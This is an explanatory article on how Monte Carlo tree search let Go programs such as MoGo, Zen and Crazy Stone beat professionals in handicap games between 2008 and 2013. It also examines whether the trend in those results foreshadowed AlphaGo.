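# Handicap wins by Go programs over professionals, 2008–2013, and whether AlphaGo broke the trend

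## What is a handicap game, and how did programs become able to win one?

For decades, the best programs for the board game Go played like weak amateurs. Between 2008 and 2013 they began to beat professionals, but only in handicap games, in which the weaker player gets a head start. MoGo beat Kim Myungwan, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, and Crazy Stone beat Ishida Yoshio. In 2015 and 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat professionals without a head start. People who study the pace of AI progress disagree about whether that was a sudden jump, and the handicap games matter to the dispute because they show how strong programs already were.

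### The game and its head starts

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 lines by 19. Stones never move. A player captures a connected block of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, then takes the block off the board. The aim is to hold more of the board than the opponent at the end. Under Chinese rules, which most programs use, each side counts its stones plus the empty points they surround. In an even game, Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White gets free points, called komi, typically 6.5 or 7.5.

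When one Go player is clearly stronger, the two usually play with handicap stones. The weaker player takes Black and has several stones on the board before White's first move. Beginners hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 kyu as they improve, and then amateur dan ranks count up from 1 dan. A gap of one amateur rank means about one stone, so a 3 dan gives a 1 dan two stones, and the two should then win about equally often. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1p to 9p, with much smaller steps. Nick Wedd, in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, counts one professional grade as a third of a stone and puts a 9p level with an amateur 9 dan.

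Nine stones is the highest handicap in regular use, according to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, a 2013 survey by the Go programmers Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud. It corresponds to a gap of nine ranks, and nine ranks below 9 dan is 1 kyu, just short of the first amateur dan. So a player who can hold a top professional to an equal score at nine stones is a decent amateur, and would have almost no chance against the same professional in an even game.

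### Why the chess recipe failed

A chess program builds a tree of moves and replies down to some depth. It scores the positions at the tips with an evaluation function, a quick formula that gives a lot of weight to the material on the board. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. Alpha-beta pruning saves time by skipping branches that cannot change the answer.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 overview, gives about 200 possible moves per turn in Go and 37 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering roughly 1.6 billion sequences in Go, compared with 1.9 million in chess.

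The evaluation function, which scores a position, was probably a worse problem for Go programs than the game's size, though size gets most of the attention. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, noted in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that Go on the small 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn, yet chess methods still could not produce a program that beat experienced humans at it. Counting material is close to useless in Go, because a player who is behind on territory often has the better strategic position. Chess programs can also wait until no captures are pending before they score a position, but Go positions are seldom that quiet. Gelly and Silver observed in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (2011) that a stone may show its real effect only 50 or 100 moves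 later.

Programmers tried to fill the gap by coding Go knowledge by hand. A typical program of the 1990s contained several thousand patterns of stones, special searches for captures, and a map of the stones' influence across the board. This took a lot of work and improved play only modestly, as the Ing Prize results show.

From 1985 to 2000 the Ing Foundation in Taiwan sponsored a yearly computer Go tournament, and the winning program then played a challenge match against young humans. In the later years its opponents were three inseis, trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan. The foundation offered a separate prize at each handicap for winning two games out of three. According to Wedd's records at computer-go.info, Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won the prizes at 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and at 11 stones in 1997. No program won the next prize, 400,000 Taiwanese dollars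 at nine stones. Many Faces of Go, Go4++ and Wulu tried in 1998, 1999 and 2000 and lost all nine games between them.

Even that record may flatter the programs, because the trainees had little practice against them. Jean-loup Gailly, a mere 5 kyu who had spent many games studying HandTalk's weaknesses, beat it in 1998 while giving it at least 17 stones. (This was the commercial version, which may have been weaker than the one that competed for the prize.)

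### Random games in place of judgement

In 1993 Bernd Brügmann tried judging a Go position by finishing the game at random many times and counting how often each side won. Each of these simulated games is called a playout. A finished Go game is easy to score, though a mid-game position is not, so every playout gives a definite result. The averages are noisy, and according to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* (Coulom, 2007), an estimate accurate to about one percentage point takes 10,000 playouts.

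Brügmann's program was much weaker than the hand-built ones, and for several years few people followed it up. It lacked a search tree. Suppose a move makes a big threat with exactly one good answer. A random opponent usually misses that answer, so the move looks excellent, and more playouts only make the wrong estimate more precise.

Coulom's 2006 paper joined the playouts to a tree that grows as they come in, which is the method now known as Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. It repeats four steps:

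1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree it has built so far, taking the highest-scoring move at each position, until it reaches the edge.
2. Expansion. It adds one new position to the tree.
3. Playout. From there it plays a fast, partly random game to the end.
4. Update. It goes back along the path and adds the win or loss to the counts at every position it passed through.

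When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often. The search can now find the one good answer to a threat. Because that answer wins for the opponent, later rounds choose it more often, and the threat's average result falls. The tree also grows deeper where moves do well and stays shallow elsewhere, which makes 200 legal moves much easier to handle. The method doesn't require anyone to write an evaluation function.

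Coulom tested this on 9×9. Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Indigo, an earlier program based on random playouts. Against GNU Go, a conventional program, it won 25% with four minutes per game and 36% with sixteen. It was still weaker than GNU Go, but it improved with more time. Coulom doubted the method would work on the full board, writing that a search of the whole position "does not seem reasonable" on 19×19. But in 2007 MoGo used this kind of search to win the 19×19 event at the Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs.

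### Which move to try next

Crazy Stone had its own formula for the selection step, but the rule that caught on came from *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), by Kocsis and Szepesvári, two researchers in Budapest. They treated each position in the tree as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler wants to play the machine that has paid best so far, but also has to give the others a fair trial in case their early results were bad luck. Statisticians had already worked out good strategies for this problem, and Kocsis and Szepesvári applied one of them at every position. They called the result UCT, for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees".

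Take a move that the search has tried n times, with w wins, at a position it has visited N times in all. In its common form, the rule gives the move the score

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where ln is the natural logarithm and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The w/n part is the win rate so far. The other part is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the move collects visits of its own and creeps up while the search is busy elsewhere.

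Suppose N = 100 and c = 1. A move with 48 wins in 80 visits has a win rate of 0.60 and a bonus of √(4.61/80), or 0.24, so it scores about 0.84. Another move, with 10 wins in 20 visits, has a win rate of only 0.50 but a bonus of 0.48, so it scores about 0.98 and the search tries it next. If it then loses five playouts in a row, its score drops to about 0.83 and the search goes back to the first move.

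Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of UCT settling on a wrong move falls to zero as the number of playouts grows, but this may take far longer than any game allows. In their experiments on artificial game trees, UCT needed about as many steps as alpha-beta to reach the right move every time, though sometimes fewer if an occasional mistake was acceptable. UCT's advantage in Go was therefore that it didn't need an evaluation function, which nobody knew how to write for the game.

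### What MoGo, Crazy Stone and Zen added

Purely random playouts are mostly nonsense, and much of the progress after 2006 came from making them more sensible. Wang and Gelly's MoGo was the first Go program to use UCT. *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go* describes a short list of rules for its playouts. If the last move threatens to capture some stones, the playout tries to save them. Otherwise it looks at the eight points around that move for one that fits a known 3×3 pattern, then for a capture anywhere on the board, and plays at random only if it finds neither. With 70,000 playouts per move on 9×9, these rules raised MoGo's win rate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%. The improvement depended on answering the previous move, since the estimates got worse when Wang and Gelly applied the same patterns all over the board.

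Stronger playout moves do not always make the program stronger. Sylvain Gelly and David Silver found early on that a playout with better moves can still give a worse estimate. Couëtoux and colleagues explain that balancing Black's and White's mistakes matters more than making the moves stronger.

MoGo's other big addition was rapid action value estimation (RAVE), a way of sharing statistics between moves. Gelly and Silver's *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007) tested it on 9×9. Plain MCTS judges a move only by the playouts that made it right away. RAVE also counts every playout in which the same player made that move later. Since an average playout covers almost half the moves on the board, a few hundred playouts give some information about nearly all of them. The information is rough, because a move that is vital now may be useless in twenty turns, so the program relies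 on it early and phases it out. One common formula gives the ordinary win rate a weight of √(n/(n + 3k)), where n is the number of times the search has tried the move. The weight starts at zero, reaches one half after k tries, and then approaches one.

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* reports that once MoGo used RAVE, the best value of c turned out to be zero. The exploration bonus, the part of UCT backed by a theorem, was no longer needed, probably because RAVE kept updating the estimates for neglected moves. Couëtoux and colleagues go further, saying that on large problems the slot-machine part is not fundamental to MCTS's success, and that Go knowledge in the tree and the playouts matters much more.

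Crazy Stone learned some of that knowledge from human games. Coulom (2007), in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, treated each move in a game record as a victory over the moves the player could have made instead. The method then rated the features of the winning moves, such as the shape of the surrounding stones or the distance from the previous move, much as a chess federation rates players. From only 652 games, it learned to predict the human's move 34.9% of the time. Crazy Stone used these ratings in its playouts and to sort the moves in its search tree, where it considered only the most promising at first and gradually added the rest. On 19×19 boards, Coulom put the version without patterns at about 30 kyu, roughly a beginner, on the online server KGS, and the version with them at 2 kyu.

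Zen is harder to describe because its makers published much less about it. *2011 Super Computer Go* (Shotwell, 2011) credits the program to Ojima Yoji and Hideki Kato. Couëtoux and colleagues name it as the example of a trend towards "heavy" playouts, which use a lot of human Go knowledge and so run more slowly. Programmers still normally coded such knowledge by hand at the end of 2013, years before AlphaGo's neural networks replaced much of that hand-coding.

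### Why more processors started to help

According to computer-go.info, faster computers did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs used the extra speed to search deeper, but Go programs that did the same still relied on a bad evaluation function to judge the positions they reached. Alpha-beta search is also hard to split between processors, because what it can skip in one branch depends on what it has already found in the others.

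Playouts are much easier to divide up. Several processors can share one tree, each running its own playouts. Wang and Gelly did this with four processors and gained about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of games against the old version. The processors may all explore the same promising path, however. A common fix is to record a fake loss along a path when one processor starts down it, so that the others explore other paths, and to correct the record when the real result arrives. On a cluster, where the machines share no memory, MoGo grew a separate tree on each machine and exchanged the main statistics about three times a second. This let it run on 800 cores of the Dutch supercomputer Huygens.

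Adding playouts brought diminishing returns, partly because MCTS uses past playouts to decide where the next one should go, and playouts that run at the same time can't use each other's results. Even apart from that, each doubling helped less than the one before. On the full board, MoGo with 2,000 playouts per move won 90.5% of its games against a copy of itself with 1,000, but with 512,000 it won only 58.5% against a copy with 256,000. In some positions, more playouts hardly helped. In a capturing race, where two groups each try to surround the other first, dozens of move orders can lead to the same result, and the search wastes playouts ranking them, while a human just counts the empty points next to each group.

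## What happened in the games of 2008 to 2013?

Professionals lost famous games to MoGo, Zen and Crazy Stone in these years, but they also won many, often at the same handicap as a loss and once on the same day. This selection of full-board games comes from the list that Wedd keeps at computer-go.info.

| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap stones | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2008 | Taranu 5p | MoGo | 9 | Taranu |
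| 7 August 2008 | Kim 8p | MoGo | 9 | MoGo |
| September 2008 | Kim 8p | MoGo | 7 | Kim, twice |
| 14 December 2008 | Aoba 4p | Crazy Stone | 7 | Crazy Stone |
| February 2009 | Chou 9p | MoGo | 7 | Chou, 3–1 |
| 28 July 2010 | Taranu 5p | MoGoTW (a later MoGo) | 7 | MoGoTW |
| 17 March 2012 | Takemiya 9p | Zen | 5, then 4 | Zen, twice |
| 12 June 2012 | Missingham 6p | Zen | 4 | Missingham |
| 13 June 2012 | Chou 9p | Zen | 4 | Zen |
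| 1 August 2012 | Taranu 5p | Crazy Stone | 4 | One game each |
| 20 March 2013 | Ishida 9p | Zen | 4 | Ishida |
| 20 March 2013 | Ishida 9p | Crazy Stone | 4 | Crazy Stone |

### Nine stones in Paris and Portland

In March 2008 MoGo played Catalin Taranu, a Romanian 5p, in Paris. It won one of three even games on the 9×9 board. *Supercomputer beats Go pro* (Audibert, Chaslot and colleagues, 2008), a poster by MoGo's developers, describes this as the first time a program beat a professional at that size. The next day MoGo received a nine-stone handicap on the full board and lost. It had hardware trouble all weekend. Its 256-core machine worked for only one of the 9×9 games, the one it won, and the full-board game ran partly on that machine and partly on a four-core one.

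The famous game was played on 7 August 2008 at the US Go Congress in Portland, Oregon. The American Go E-Journal (2008), the newsletter of the American Go Association, reported that MoGo beat Kim Myungwan 8p by 1.5 points with nine stones, while more than 500 people watched online. Hearn (2008), in *Computer beats pro at US Go Congress*, wrote that most of the audience was shocked because everyone had assumed the computer would lose badly, as usual. The previous high-profile match Hearn cited was in 1997, when Janice Kim, then 1p, gave HandTalk 25 stones and still won.

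The clock mattered a lot. A joint press release by Maastricht University, NCF, NWO Physical Sciences and SARA (2008) dates three blitz games between Kim and MoGo to 5 August, two days before the main game. Kim won easily at nine stones and at eleven, and lost only at twelve, by 3.5 points. The main game was a one-hour game, and a reader of the newsletter pointed out that Kim used about 11 minutes of it and MoGo about 50. So MoGo had far more time for its playouts than in the blitz games, while Kim played the whole game at close to blitz speed. (The same press release calls this the first victory of a computer over a human at Go, which is wrong by at least 17 years, as Goliath's Ing Prize shows.)

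Kim rated MoGo "two or maybe three dan", an amateur rank, and said it made some 5-dan moves, especially in the lower right corner, where it took an early lead by exploiting his mistake. He didn't blame the time limit for his loss. He thought he had no chance at nine stones and would have trouble even at eight.

The 1.5-point margin is a poor measure of how close the game was, because MoGo's search counted only wins and losses, so a lead of half a point was as good as a lead of fifty. Kim noticed that once MoGo was ahead, it answered his aggressive moves with safe ones, even when that meant giving up some stones.

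Huygens, the supercomputer MoGo ran on, had gone into full service only six days earlier. Wedd lists MoGo as using 800 four-core nodes, or 3,200 cores, but the MoGo Team wrote to a computer Go mailing list the day after the game that it had used 25 32-core nodes, or 800 cores. The team's figure must be right, because the whole machine had only 104 nodes. Even so, by the team's numbers, MoGo had more than a thousand times the arithmetic speed of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

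David Doshay, who wrote the rival program SlugGo, had suggested the match, and the result surprised him. In a correction printed in the American Go E-Journal of 11 August 2008, he said that programs had improved by seven to nine stones "in the last few years" and that the next nine would surely come within a decade. He meant that programs would then play professionals without a handicap, not that they would be unbeatable. Seven years later, AlphaGo reached the level he had predicted.

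### Seven stones was too few for MoGo

Six weeks after Portland, Kim gave MoGo a rematch at the Cotsen Open in Los Angeles, and the American Go E-Journal of 21 September 2008 reported that he won both games. This time MoGo had only seven stones. It lost the first game, which allowed 15 minutes each, through a beginner's mistake. From move 39 to move 73 it chased some of Kim's stones in a ladder, a zigzag pursuit that works only if the fleeing stones are always one move from capture. Kim's stones had an extra empty point beside them, so the chase could never succeed. The short time limit doesn't fully explain MoGo's losses, because Kim also won the second game, which allowed 90 minutes each.

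MoGo's next opponent at seven stones was an even stronger player, Chou Chun-Hsun (also spelled Zhou Junxun), a Taiwanese 9p who had won the LG Cup, an international title, in 2007. He beat MoGo, again running on 800 cores, on 27 September 2008 and said he had known by move 30 that he would win. Olivier Teytaud, one of MoGo's programmers, reported the game to the mailing list, along with several against strong Taiwanese amateurs. MoGo beat two 6 dans with five stones, and with four it lost to another 6 dan but beat a 5 dan several times. Based on those results, MoGo was about 1 or 2 dan, slightly below Kim's guess.

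At the Taiwan Open in February 2009, Chou and MoGo played four more games at seven stones. MoGo, running on 640 cores, won one. According to Wedd, whenever a human and MoGo both won games at that event, the human lost the first and won the rest, either because of the experience or because other players had passed on tips. Among the lower-ranked professionals, Shih Chin 2p won both games at seven stones, and Chien Li-Chen 1p split two at six.

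Other programs fared no better against top-ranked professionals. In August 2009 Kim beat Many Faces of Go at seven stones, O Meien 9p beat Zen, and Chou beat Many Faces of Go, Zen and MoGo. By a count of the games on Wedd's list, professionals ranked 8p or 9p won eleven of their twelve seven-stone games in 2008 and 2009. Judging the programs of that time by the Portland game alone would probably overestimate them.

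Crazy Stone had better results, though against a lower-ranked opponent. It beat Aoba Kaori 4p with eight stones in September 2008. On 14 December it beat her again with seven, after winning the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo. Coulom's *Crazy Stone Wins Second UEC Cup* calls this the first win by a program over a professional with a handicap that small. Crazy Stone ran on eight cores in both games, a hundredth of the number MoGo used against Kim, so it did not need a supercomputer to win.

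American Go E-Journal's *Computer Defeats Pro At 7 Stones* (2008) relayed an estimate by Darren Cook, a member of the mailing list, that the program was 4 or 5 dan by Japanese standards but perhaps only 2 or 3 dan in Europe. Amateur ranks vary between countries, and Japanese ranks are the more generous. This matters for the games that followed because the professionals who judged them were Japanese.

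### Zen against Takemiya

Over the next three years the handicaps came down, mostly because of Zen. It beat Aoba at six stones in November 2010, Hayashi Kozo 6p at five in August 2011, and Tei Meiko 9p at six in December 2011. The other leading programs did worse. Tei beat Fuego and Kobayashi Chizu 5p beat Erica, both at six stones. In Taipei in June 2011, four professionals won six of eight six-stone games against a group of programs that included Zen.

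On 17 March 2012 Zen played two games against Takemiya Masaki 9p at the University of Electro-Communications. The Nihon Ki-in (2012), Japan's main professional Go organisation, reported that Zen won the first game by 11 points with five stones. The handicap was to go up or down by one stone depending on that result, so Zen had four stones in the second game, which it won by 20 points. Before the match, one member of an online forum had thought Zen very likely to win with five stones but expected four to be very hard.

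Records of this match differ on several points. The organisers' list, in the University of Electro-Communications' *「第８回ＵＥＣ杯コンピュータ囲碁大会」企画書* (2014), gives margins of 10 and 19 points and a handicap of five stones in both games. A one-point difference could come from counting under different rules. The five-stone handicap listed for the second game looks like a mistake, given the plan and the reports from the time.

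Wedd's list gives the time limits for Takemiya's games against Zen as three hours each, then 30 seconds a move. But *Takemiya versus Zen19 on March 17* (Sigaty, 2012), which relayed the Nihon Ki-in's announcement before the match, gives 30 minutes each, then 60 seconds a move. *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (American Go E-Journal, 2012) has the same figures. The shorter limits must be right, because both games had to be finished in one afternoon, by six, and two games at three hours a side could have taken twelve hours.

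Zen ran on four ordinary PCs with about two dozen cores in total. Its team used the same set-up on KGS, where Zen held a rank of 5 dan at similar speeds. O Meien, who had beaten Zen at seven stones in 2009, commentated on the match. He now thought Zen might be equal to a strong amateur 6 dan in Japan.

The American Go E-Journal was more cautious. It attributed Zen's win partly to avoiding fights and judging the whole position well. A player with four extra stones can avoid fights and still win, but with fewer stones Zen would have to take more risks. The E-Journal questioned whether programs would keep improving at the same rate once they had to play that way.

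Zen lost its next four-stone game, to Joanne Missingham 6p in Taipei on 12 June 2012. The next day it beat Chou 9p, who had won three of four games against MoGo at seven stones. The 6p won and the 9p lost, which is a good reason not to read much into any single game. In November Zen won two more four-stone games against professionals at a conference in Tainan, and another against Ha Yongil 5p at 30 seconds a move.

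### Ishida's two games

Three months after the Takemiya match, the University of Electro-Communications and the Nihon Ki-in signed a cooperation agreement that led to a yearly event, the Densei-sen. The top two programs from the UEC Cup would each play a professional at a suitable handicap. The university wanted to measure progress regularly and in much the same way each time. This was an improvement on most earlier games, which had been one-off exhibitions with whatever time limits and computers the organisers could arrange.

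The first Densei-sen took place on 20 March 2013. The professional was Ishida Yoshio 9p, aged 64, nicknamed "the Computer" for his accurate counting of territory. Each program received a four-stone handicap. Ishida first played Zen, the cup's runner-up, and won by resignation after 222 moves. He then lost to Crazy Stone, the cup's winner.

Ishida lost to Crazy Stone by about three points. Japanese newspapers reported a margin of 3.5, the organisers' list gives 3, and *Densei matches*, a results page at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, gives 2.5. Each player had 30 minutes and then 30 seconds a move. Coulom, who operated Crazy Stone, explained in the forum thread *Crazystone with H4 beats Ishida* (tchan001, 2013) that the program thought for 25 seconds a move, which left him five seconds to enter the move. Another forum member said the program ran on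 64 cores, but Coulom gave no figure in the thread.

As in Portland, the win was probably comfortable despite the small margin. Coulom posted a graph of Crazy Stone's estimate of its winning chances, which fell only a little when Ishida invaded at the top of the board. The professional Takao Shinji also judged, on his blog, that Crazy Stone was ahead throughout. Move 52, which looked like an elementary mistake, impressed him most. A human would have thought only of cutting off a single white stone, but if White had tried to save that stone after Crazy Stone's move, a whole group would have died.

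Other moves, such as 126 and 224, puzzled forum members because they seemed to do nothing. One of them, Bill Spight, guessed that White had rescued some stones at the top in a few of the playouts, and that Crazy Stone had played a move to prevent it. If that is right, Crazy Stone was giving up a few points to make a win more certain, as Kim had noticed MoGo doing.

Ishida said the programs had the strength of an amateur 6 dan. He called Crazy Stone's opening almost perfect and admitted he had realised he was in trouble, though the newspapers added that professional level was still a long way off. Three days earlier, Crazy Stone had lost without a handicap to Taga Bungo, one of the best amateurs in Japan, which supports the newspapers' assessment.

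From the Takemiya match through the Ishida match, Zen won five of its seven four-stone games against professionals, and Crazy Stone won two of three. By then the two best programs won more often than they lost at four stones against opponents ranked from 3p to 9p, but they were still far from certain to win. In July 2013 Chou Ping-Chiang 5p won at both four and five stones at an event in Hyderabad that included Zen.

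### Players who came back

Some professionals played the programs several times over these years, which makes their results easier to compare than games between different players. Taranu beat MoGo at nine stones in March 2008. In July 2010, at the European Go Congress in Finland, he played MoGoTW, which was running on 512 cores of a Cray supercomputer. According to the forum thread *MogoTW CrayXT4/XT5 vs. Catalin Taranu 5 dan pro at EGC 2* (2010), he won convincingly on the 9×9 board and then lost on the full board at seven stones. In August 2012 he split two games against Crazy Stone at four stones. MoGo's hardware trouble in the 2008 game may explain part of the decline in his results.

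Aoba's results changed in the same direction, but in smaller steps. In 2008 she lost to Crazy Stone at eight stones and then at seven. In November 2009 she won at six, though the audience thought she was losing until near the end. Wedd names her opponent in that game as Zen, while the organisers name Crazy Stone. A year later she lost to Zen at six.

Games against amateurs without a handicap can be used to judge a program's strength without estimating what a handicap stone is worth. In December 2010 John Tromp, an amateur 2 dan, played Many Faces of Go without a handicap to settle a $1,000 bet, and won 4–0. In a rerun in January 2012, he lost 3–1 to Zen, which ran on a single 12-core PC.

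## How fast were the programs improving, and where did the trend point?

Finding a trend in these games requires comparing a nine-stone win over an 8p with a four-stone win over a 9p. Wedd worked out a conversion for computer-go.info, where he plots the strength of the leading programs from 1989 on. On his scale, their strength rose steeply between 2008 and 2012. But the projected date for programs to catch the top professionals depends heavily on which games are included, and reasonable choices give dates from 2014 to 2022.

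### From a handicap to a rank

Wedd starts by putting the human on the amateur scale, where a 9p counts as 9 dan, an 8p as 8⅔ and a 1p as 6⅓. He then subtracts the handicap, counting n stones as n − ½:

implied strength = human's rank − (n − ½)

A "one-stone" handicap is worth about half a stone. The weaker player moves first and White gets no komi, which is worth about half as much as an extra move at the start of the game. Each additional handicap stone counts in full.

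On this scale 1 dan is 1, 1 kyu is 0 and 2 kyu is −1. Kim's loss to MoGo at nine stones gives 8⅔ − 8½, or about 0.2, roughly 1 kyu. MoGo's one seven-stone win over Chou in February 2009 gives 9 − 6½ = 2.5. Zen's win over Aoba at six stones in November 2010 gives 1.8, and its wins over Hayashi and Tei in 2011 each give 3.5. Takemiya's and Ishida's losses at four stones each give 9 − 3½ = 5.5.

Wedd treats each result as a rough bound on the program's strength. When the human loses, Wedd draws a dark band on the graph from one stone below the implied strength down to the bottom, meaning that the program was probably not that weak. When the human wins, Wedd draws a white band from one stone above the implied strength up to the top. Kim's loss is therefore evidence that MoGo was stronger than about 2 kyu, but it doesn't show how much stronger.

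### When would a program reach 9 dan?

The simplest forecast is a straight line through the wins over Kim and Takemiya, extended to 9, the level of a 9p. Between those wins, the programs' implied strength rose by 5.3 ranks in 3.6 years, or about 1.5 ranks a year. At that rate, the remaining 3.5 ranks would take another 2.4 years, until mid-2014.

The dates in this table come from applying Wedd's conversion to pairs of wins on his list, and are not his own. All three later wins have the same implied strength, 5.5 dan, and the last is a four-stone win over Cho Chikun 9p. The numbers in brackets are ranks gained per year.

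| First win | To Takemiya, March 2012 | To Ishida, March 2013 | To Cho, March 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, August 2008 (0.2 dan) | mid-2014 (1.5) | spring 2016 (1.2) | mid-2019 (0.8) |
| Chou, February 2009 (2.5 dan) | autumn 2015 (1.0) | start of 2018 (0.7) | spring 2022 (0.5) |

Starting the trend six months later, with Chou instead of Kim, delays the projected date by one to three years. Ending it in 2015 instead of 2012 delays the date by five years or more, because the best win over a professional was no better in 2015 than in 2012.

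The Kim game is probably too low a starting point, since Kim judged MoGo to be 2 or 3 dan and its results against Taiwanese amateurs suggested 1 or 2. MoGo lost the other three games of the Chou match, so the game it won is probably too high a starting point. If MoGo was about 1.5 dan in August 2008, the line through the Takemiya match reaches 9 dan in spring 2015, and the line through March 2015 reaches it around the end of 2020.

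Going further back doesn't settle where the trend pointed, because progress was never steady. By the same conversion, Goliath was about 12 or 13 kyu when it won its Ing prize in 1991, and HandTalk was 5 or 6 kyu in 1997, a gain of 1.2 ranks a year. The rate fell to 0.4 ranks a year from then until the Kim game, rose to 1.5 between that game and the Takemiya match, and then dropped to zero. At the average rate from 1991 to March 2015, 0.7 ranks a year, programs would have drawn level with a 9p around the start of 2020.

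*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how fast various kinds of software were improving, estimated that Go programs gained about one stone a year. At that rate, starting from Crazy Stone's level against Ishida, a program would have been able to play him even in autumn 2016. Grace made little use of the games against professionals, finding them hard to interpret because of the handicaps, and relied more on the Ing challenges and online ranks.

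### Three years at four stones

The yearly Densei-sen is the best place to look for progress after 2013. On 21 March 2014 Yoda Norimoto 9p gave four stones to Crazy Stone and then to Zen. Crazy Stone won and Zen lost, as they had against Ishida at the same handicap a year earlier, but this time Zen's loss was close. The Go programmer Martin Müller, who was in the audience, reported in *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* that Zen had been a few points ahead before it made several mistakes in the endgame. It resigned when it was about a point and a half behind.

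On 17 March 2015 the professional was Cho Chikun. He lost to the Korean program DolBaram at four stones, then beat Crazy Stone at three. (Power (2015), in *The Power Report*, names Zen as the loser at three stones. That must be a slip, because Power also reports that Zen went out of the UEC Cup in the quarter-finals and that Crazy Stone and DolBaram were the finalists. Wedd has Crazy Stone.)

In three years of the Densei-sen, programs won three of five games against 9p players at four stones and lost the only game at three stones. These results are about what one would expect if four stones was the right handicap throughout.

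The stall is partly due to how organisers set the handicaps. Wedd's list has no three-stone game against a professional between the Takemiya match and March 2015. Even a win over a 9p at four stones counts as only 5.5 dan, so no program could have scored higher during that time, however strong it was. But a program that had gained two or three ranks since 2012 should have won nearly all its four-stone games, and none did. If anything, the results got worse later in 2015. Shimosaka Miori 2p beat Zen at three stones. At four stones, Zen lost twice to Chou Ping-Chiang 6p in Istanbul, then won only one of three games against professionals in Taiwan in September.

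In *Human vs. Computer Go*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2016) describe 2012 to 2015 as a "four-stone handicap barrier". Several of them had organised or played in the Taiwanese matches.

### Ranks on KGS

The KGS server calculates each account's rank from its games against other users, so a KGS rank depends much less on luck than the result of an exhibition game does. Grace found that Zen's KGS rank rose by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2012, and a separate list of other programs' ranks showed about the same rate.

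Go players expected this to continue. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, a forum thread with a poll that closed in April 2012, 22 of 27 voters thought a program would hold a steady 7 dan within two years. Three years later, Power still gave Zen's rank as 5 or 6 dan. It had been 5 dan at the time of the Takemiya match, so the KGS ranks show much the same stall as the games against professionals, at about the same level. Zen first reached 7 dan, briefly, in January 2016, reportedly after its makers added neural networks.

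Even 6 dan may have overstated the programs' strength. In another forum thread, *when do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015), members pointed out that Crazy Stone had reached 6 dan in very fast games, but a version of Zen playing at slower speeds was only 3 dan. Slow games against strong amateurs support this. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a match without a handicap 3–1 to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, with an hour each.

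### How much can one win show?

A win shows only that the program was probably not much weaker than the strength the result implies. Many Faces of Go beat James Kerwin 1p at seven stones in February 2009, which implies a strength of about −0.2, or 1 kyu. Kerwin was a lower-ranked professional, so a win against him at seven stones could not have implied a higher strength. Many Faces of Go may therefore have been no weaker than MoGo was against Kim six months earlier.

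Single games are also very noisy. Taken at face value, Zen's loss to Yu Li-Chun 1p at four stones in September 2015 would mean it was at most 2.8 dan, while the 2012 game would mean it was at least 5.5 dan three years earlier. There were upsets between programs too. Nomitan knocked Zen out of the 2015 UEC Cup despite being only 2 or 3 dan on KGS.

This noise becomes a bias when the trend uses only famous wins. Suppose the fair handicap between a program and a 9p is five stones. The program will still win some games at four, and those wins make the news. The more games it plays, the better its best result will look, even if the program never changes. MoGo's single win over Chou may well have been this kind of luck, but Zen's win over Takemiya wasn't just luck, since Zen kept winning at four stones that year.

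Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people play one or two levels below their usual strength when they first face a new program, because they try out moves to see how good it is. If that holds for all these games, the slope of the trend stays the same but every point on it is too high. Parity would then come about a year later on the fastest line in the table and two to four years later on the slowest.

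By contrast, the differences in hardware make the games understate how much the software improved. MoGo used 800 cores against Kim, while Zen later used about two dozen against Takemiya, a difference of about five doublings. Grace estimates that each doubling of computing power added around 100 Elo points to a Go program, though less at higher levels. The trend after 2012 also describes programs that one or two people wrote and ran on a few PCs, so it is a poor guide to what a large company could do.

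Wedd's scale is also flawed because it treats a stone as meaning the same at every level and ranks from different countries and servers as equal, though he admits the ranks are not. His "leading programs" may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of their day.

### Playing badly when far ahead

Handicap games cause a problem for Monte Carlo tree search that also affects the trend. Crazy Stone's game against Yoda is a harmless example. According to Müller's record of the game (2014), Crazy Stone was ten points ahead after move 203, with only three small moves left. It then gave up seven points by placing stones inside its own territory. With half a point of komi for Yoda, it won by 2.5. The search counts only wins, so the lost points made no difference to it, as in MoGo's game against Kim.

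The problem is harmful at the start of the game, when the program is far ahead but a strong opponent has 200 moves to catch up. Baudiš (2011) attributes it to a low signal-to-noise ratio. When almost every playout is a win, good and bad moves have nearly the same win rate.

Suppose, as a made-up but plausible example, that the final scores of the playouts have a standard deviation of 20 points. In a level game, a move that gains five points raises the win rate from 50% to about 60%, which is easy to detect. With a lead of 40 points, the same move raises it from 97.7% to 98.8%, and the program needs about six times as many playouts to be equally sure that the move is better. With a lead of 60 points, it needs more than 60 times as many. So a program playing Black with a big handicap chooses almost at random among moves that all seem to win, and gives away its lead until the game is close enough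 for the search to work properly, by which time it may be too late to win. Baudiš writes that the handicap is "in some sense a disadvantage for the computer".

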